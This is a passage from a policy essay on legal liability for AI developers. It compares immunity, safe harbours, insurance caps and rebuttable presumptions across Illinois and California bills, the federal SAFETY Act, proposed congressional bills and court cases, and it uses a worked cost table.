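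The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators could still revive it before their term ends in January 2027, but they have since chosen a different law.

That law is SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and only state agencies can enforce the law. Victims therefore can't sue a developer for breaking it, but they can still sue for ordinary negligence and use the published audit summary as evidence.

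Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "safe-harbor provision" that lets a developer comply with the new law by meeting a designated equivalent set of requirements, which saves it from doing the same paperwork for several governments. The frontier laws in California and New York have similar provisions. This kind of safe harbor is different from a release from liability.

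Illinois's experience weakens one practical argument for immunity, that legislators must offer it to win the industry's support for safety rules. SB 3444 offered developers immunity in return for a plan that nobody had to check. About two months after that bill stalled in committee, the state had a law that required audits and gave no immunity, and two of the largest developers had supported the law.

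### From a shield to a piece of evidence

California started with an even broader immunity but ended with almost none. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose product was certified at the time of an injury would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

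This defence went further than SB 3444. It covered small accidents as well as catastrophes, applied to ordinary AI applications as well as frontier models, and protected even reckless developers. In exchange, it would have required someone other than the developer to check the product.

Under the bill, the certifying bodies would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifying body. If a certified model caused significant harm, the attorney general could have stopped the body that certified it from certifying anything else. But the people already injured would have had no claim, because the model had a valid certificate at the time.

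The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity makes companies less careful and forces injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It then approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of plaintiffs' lawyers, unusual allies, both opposed the bill at the time.

Legislators removed the defence as they rewrote the bill. By June 2026 the bill mainly set standards for auditors, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further revised version on 9 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to use one.

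If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a prior audit of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. Victims could also use the audit to show that the auditor found the fault and the developer ignored it. Failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

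Anthropic had proposed something similar in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed. It wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

### Liability up to the insurance limit

The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, gives victims at least some money. After the September 11th attacks, companies were reluctant to sell products such as bomb detectors, because a single failure could lead to ruinous lawsuits. The Act lets the Department of Homeland Security approve an anti-terrorism product or service and decide how much liability insurance its seller must carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, victims can sue only the seller, and the seller's total liability is capped at the amount of insurance it was required to carry.

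The department cannot require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy, or so much that the premiums would distort the product's price. Suppose it requires $500 million of coverage and an attack does $5 billion of damage that a court would otherwise blame on the product. Victims receive at most $500 million and cannot claim the other $4.5 billion from the seller's own assets, its suppliers or the stadium that used the product. The Act channels liability to the seller and caps it, but has no fund to compensate victims beyond the cap, as there is for oil tanker spills.

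A seller can also apply for a second level of approval, called certification, which gives it almost full immunity. Courts must then presume that the seller has a defence Congress borrowed from military contracting. Even if the product was poorly designed, victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave the department information about the product.

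The Act's most prominent test came after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert in 2017. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018 and asked courts to rule that it owed them nothing. The concert's security company had a SAFETY Act certification, and MGM argued that victims could sue only that company. If MGM was right and the security company's own defence held, the victims would have had nobody to sue. The courts never decided, because MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million, most of it from insurers. The government had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, so MGM's argument might have failed anyway.

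The Act suits a company that sells protection against someone else's attack. A foundation model may protect a waterworks from criminals, but it can also be the source of the danger. The same terms for a general-purpose model would cap a developer's liability for risks it created itself.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would release developers from lawsuits over errors that AI makes when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish documents on how the model works, how well it performs and where it fails. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

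With this kind of release, insurance could still cover some of the harm, because a patient could sue the doctor and most American doctors have malpractice insurance. If one faulty model misled 1,000 doctors, 1,000 separate policies might be available. But a doctor owes nothing if she took reasonable care, and relying on a generally good model with a fault that nobody had noticed might well be reasonable. In that case, neither the doctor nor the developer would pay. This approach also relies on a professional checking what the model does, which is less true of an agent that acts by itself.

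Other bills would make developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings or a dangerous defect. States could keep stricter rules. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that would allow similar lawsuits and impose a duty of care on developers. Congress has passed none of these bills.

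Either of the last two would remove the doubt over whether a model is a product, which is one obstacle in the waterworks case. Neither would provide extra money for claims the developer couldn't pay, so, like the Future of Life Institute's bill, they would help victims most when the developer was rich.

A federal safety law could also release developers from liability without mentioning immunity, by overriding state law, as the federal statute on medical devices did in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its catheters burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that he could not use state law to claim that the design was unsafe, because federal officials had approved the device and the statute barred states from adding different requirements. Congress had not created a fund to compensate patients in his position.

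A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim by a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though the same federal agency had approved the drug's label. The drug statute had no equivalent clause.

Developers' liability under any federal AI law could therefore depend on a similar clause. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo audits by federally licensed organisations twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If Congress passes an audit requirement and overrides state "requirements" on the same subject, developers will argue that the word includes ordinary negligence claims. Congress could prevent years of litigation by stating whether it does.

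The same committee reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for rules, modelled on aircraft regulation, that would require qualified third parties to test frontier models and would block unsafe ones. Following the aircraft model would not require releasing developers from liability. The government had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, and the victims' families could still sue Boeing.

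### Does the bargain buy more care?

The best argument for a safe harbour is that a developer can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, so it may spend too much on precautions that look good in court, or abandon a useful product. With a clear standard, the developer would know what to do and investors could estimate their risk. A safe harbour that required testing would also address Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for risks.

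How much care a firm takes under this bargain depends on the standard. The firm in the earlier example has $200 billion and could cause an $800 billion disaster. The table compares strict liability, in the first row, with four ways of limiting what that firm owes. It assumes that the firm does no more than the law requires unless extra care saves it money.

| Condition for protection | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected payment to victims | Expected loss left with victims |
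|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection available | 1 | 1% | 2 | 6 |
| Publish reports, then owe nothing | 0 | 2% | 0 | 16 |
| Spend 0.5 on care, then owe nothing | 0.5 | 1.33% | 0 | 10.7 |
| Spend 2.5 on care, then owe nothing | 2.5 | 0.57% | 0 | 4.6 |
| Buy 2 of insurance, then owe no more than that | 0 | 2% | 0.04 | 16 |

(Money is in billions of dollars. The cost of publishing reports is too small to matter.)

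A demanding standard can leave victims better off on average than liability does, even though they can no longer claim damages. But the government can demand only a limited amount, because the firm would refuse a standard that cost more than the $3 billion it expects to lose on care and damages without protection. A firm with $800 billion would accept a standard costing up to $7 billion.

A release from liability is worth less to a firm if victims rarely win. Suppose they could prove their case only a quarter of the time. Without the release, the firm would spend nothing on care and expect to pay $1 billion, so it would accept only a standard that cost less than that. Even so, a standard costing just under $1 billion would roughly halve the chance of disaster and cut victims' expected uncompensated loss from $15 billion to about $8 billion. A safe harbour can therefore be an improvement where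 liability is weak.

The government could do slightly better by making the same standard compulsory and leaving liability unchanged. Victims would then bear an expected loss of $7.5 billion. California, Illinois and New York already require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so these states don't need to give up their residents' right to sue in exchange for those frameworks. A release makes more sense for precautions that a state can't easily require, perhaps because regulators don't yet know enough to write the rule.

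Any fixed standard also goes out of date, and for AI this could happen within months. Courts applying negligence law can respond to a new danger before the rules change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held two tugboats unfit because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat owners then supplied them. The owners would have won under a safe harbour based on the industry's existing practice. Certification could expire whenever a model changed, as California's original proposal partly recognised, but the certifier would still have to know what to test. In a 2025 letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, several business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

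Michigan's drug liability law gives some evidence about whether releasing companies from liability attracts investment. The 1995 law stopped patients from suing over most federally approved drugs unless the manufacturer had defrauded or bribed federal officials. Supporters hoped that it would attract drug companies, but in 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its research centre in Ann Arbor, which employed about 2,100 people. The law also kept most Michigan patients from suing over Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks, while its maker, Merck, settled claims from other states for $4.85 billion. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

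One closure does not prove that the law had no effect, but there is good reason to doubt that such laws attract companies. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so the immunity protected a manufacturer from claims by Michigan patients wherever its laboratories were. SB 3444 would likewise have limited the claims of Illinois victims while giving developers little reason to move to the state, because a developer in San Francisco would have gained as much protection from those claims as one in Chicago.

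### Immunity, presumption or cap

A rebuttable presumption is weaker than immunity. The court assumes that a developer with a certificate took reasonable care, but victims can still prove that it did not. Texas has a rule of this kind for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. Victims can overcome it by showing that the standard did not adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it. The first exception covers outdated standards, and the second discourages developers from hiding bad test results.

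The presumption would be unfair to victims if only the developer had the evidence needed to rebut it. A legislature could protect only developers that keep logs and test results and hand them over after an accident. It could also limit the presumption to what the auditor examined. For example, a certificate for a model's resistance to misuse would not protect the developer in a case about the theft of the model's weights. Under strict liability the presumption would have no effect, because liability would not depend on carelessness.

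If the developer is rich and was careless, the waterworks victims' recovery on their $44 billion claim would differ widely under the three designs. Under full immunity, they would get nothing from the developer. Under a cap tied to a $2 billion insurance policy, they would get less than 5% of their loss. Under a presumption, they could recover everything, but only if they could prove the developer was careless.

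For a start-up, the cap could be the best of the three. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets buys $50 million of insurance only because the law will then cap its liability at that amount. Its victims could collect ten times what the company owns. A law could offer the cap only to companies whose insurance exceeds their assets, and keep richer companies liable for up to everything they have.
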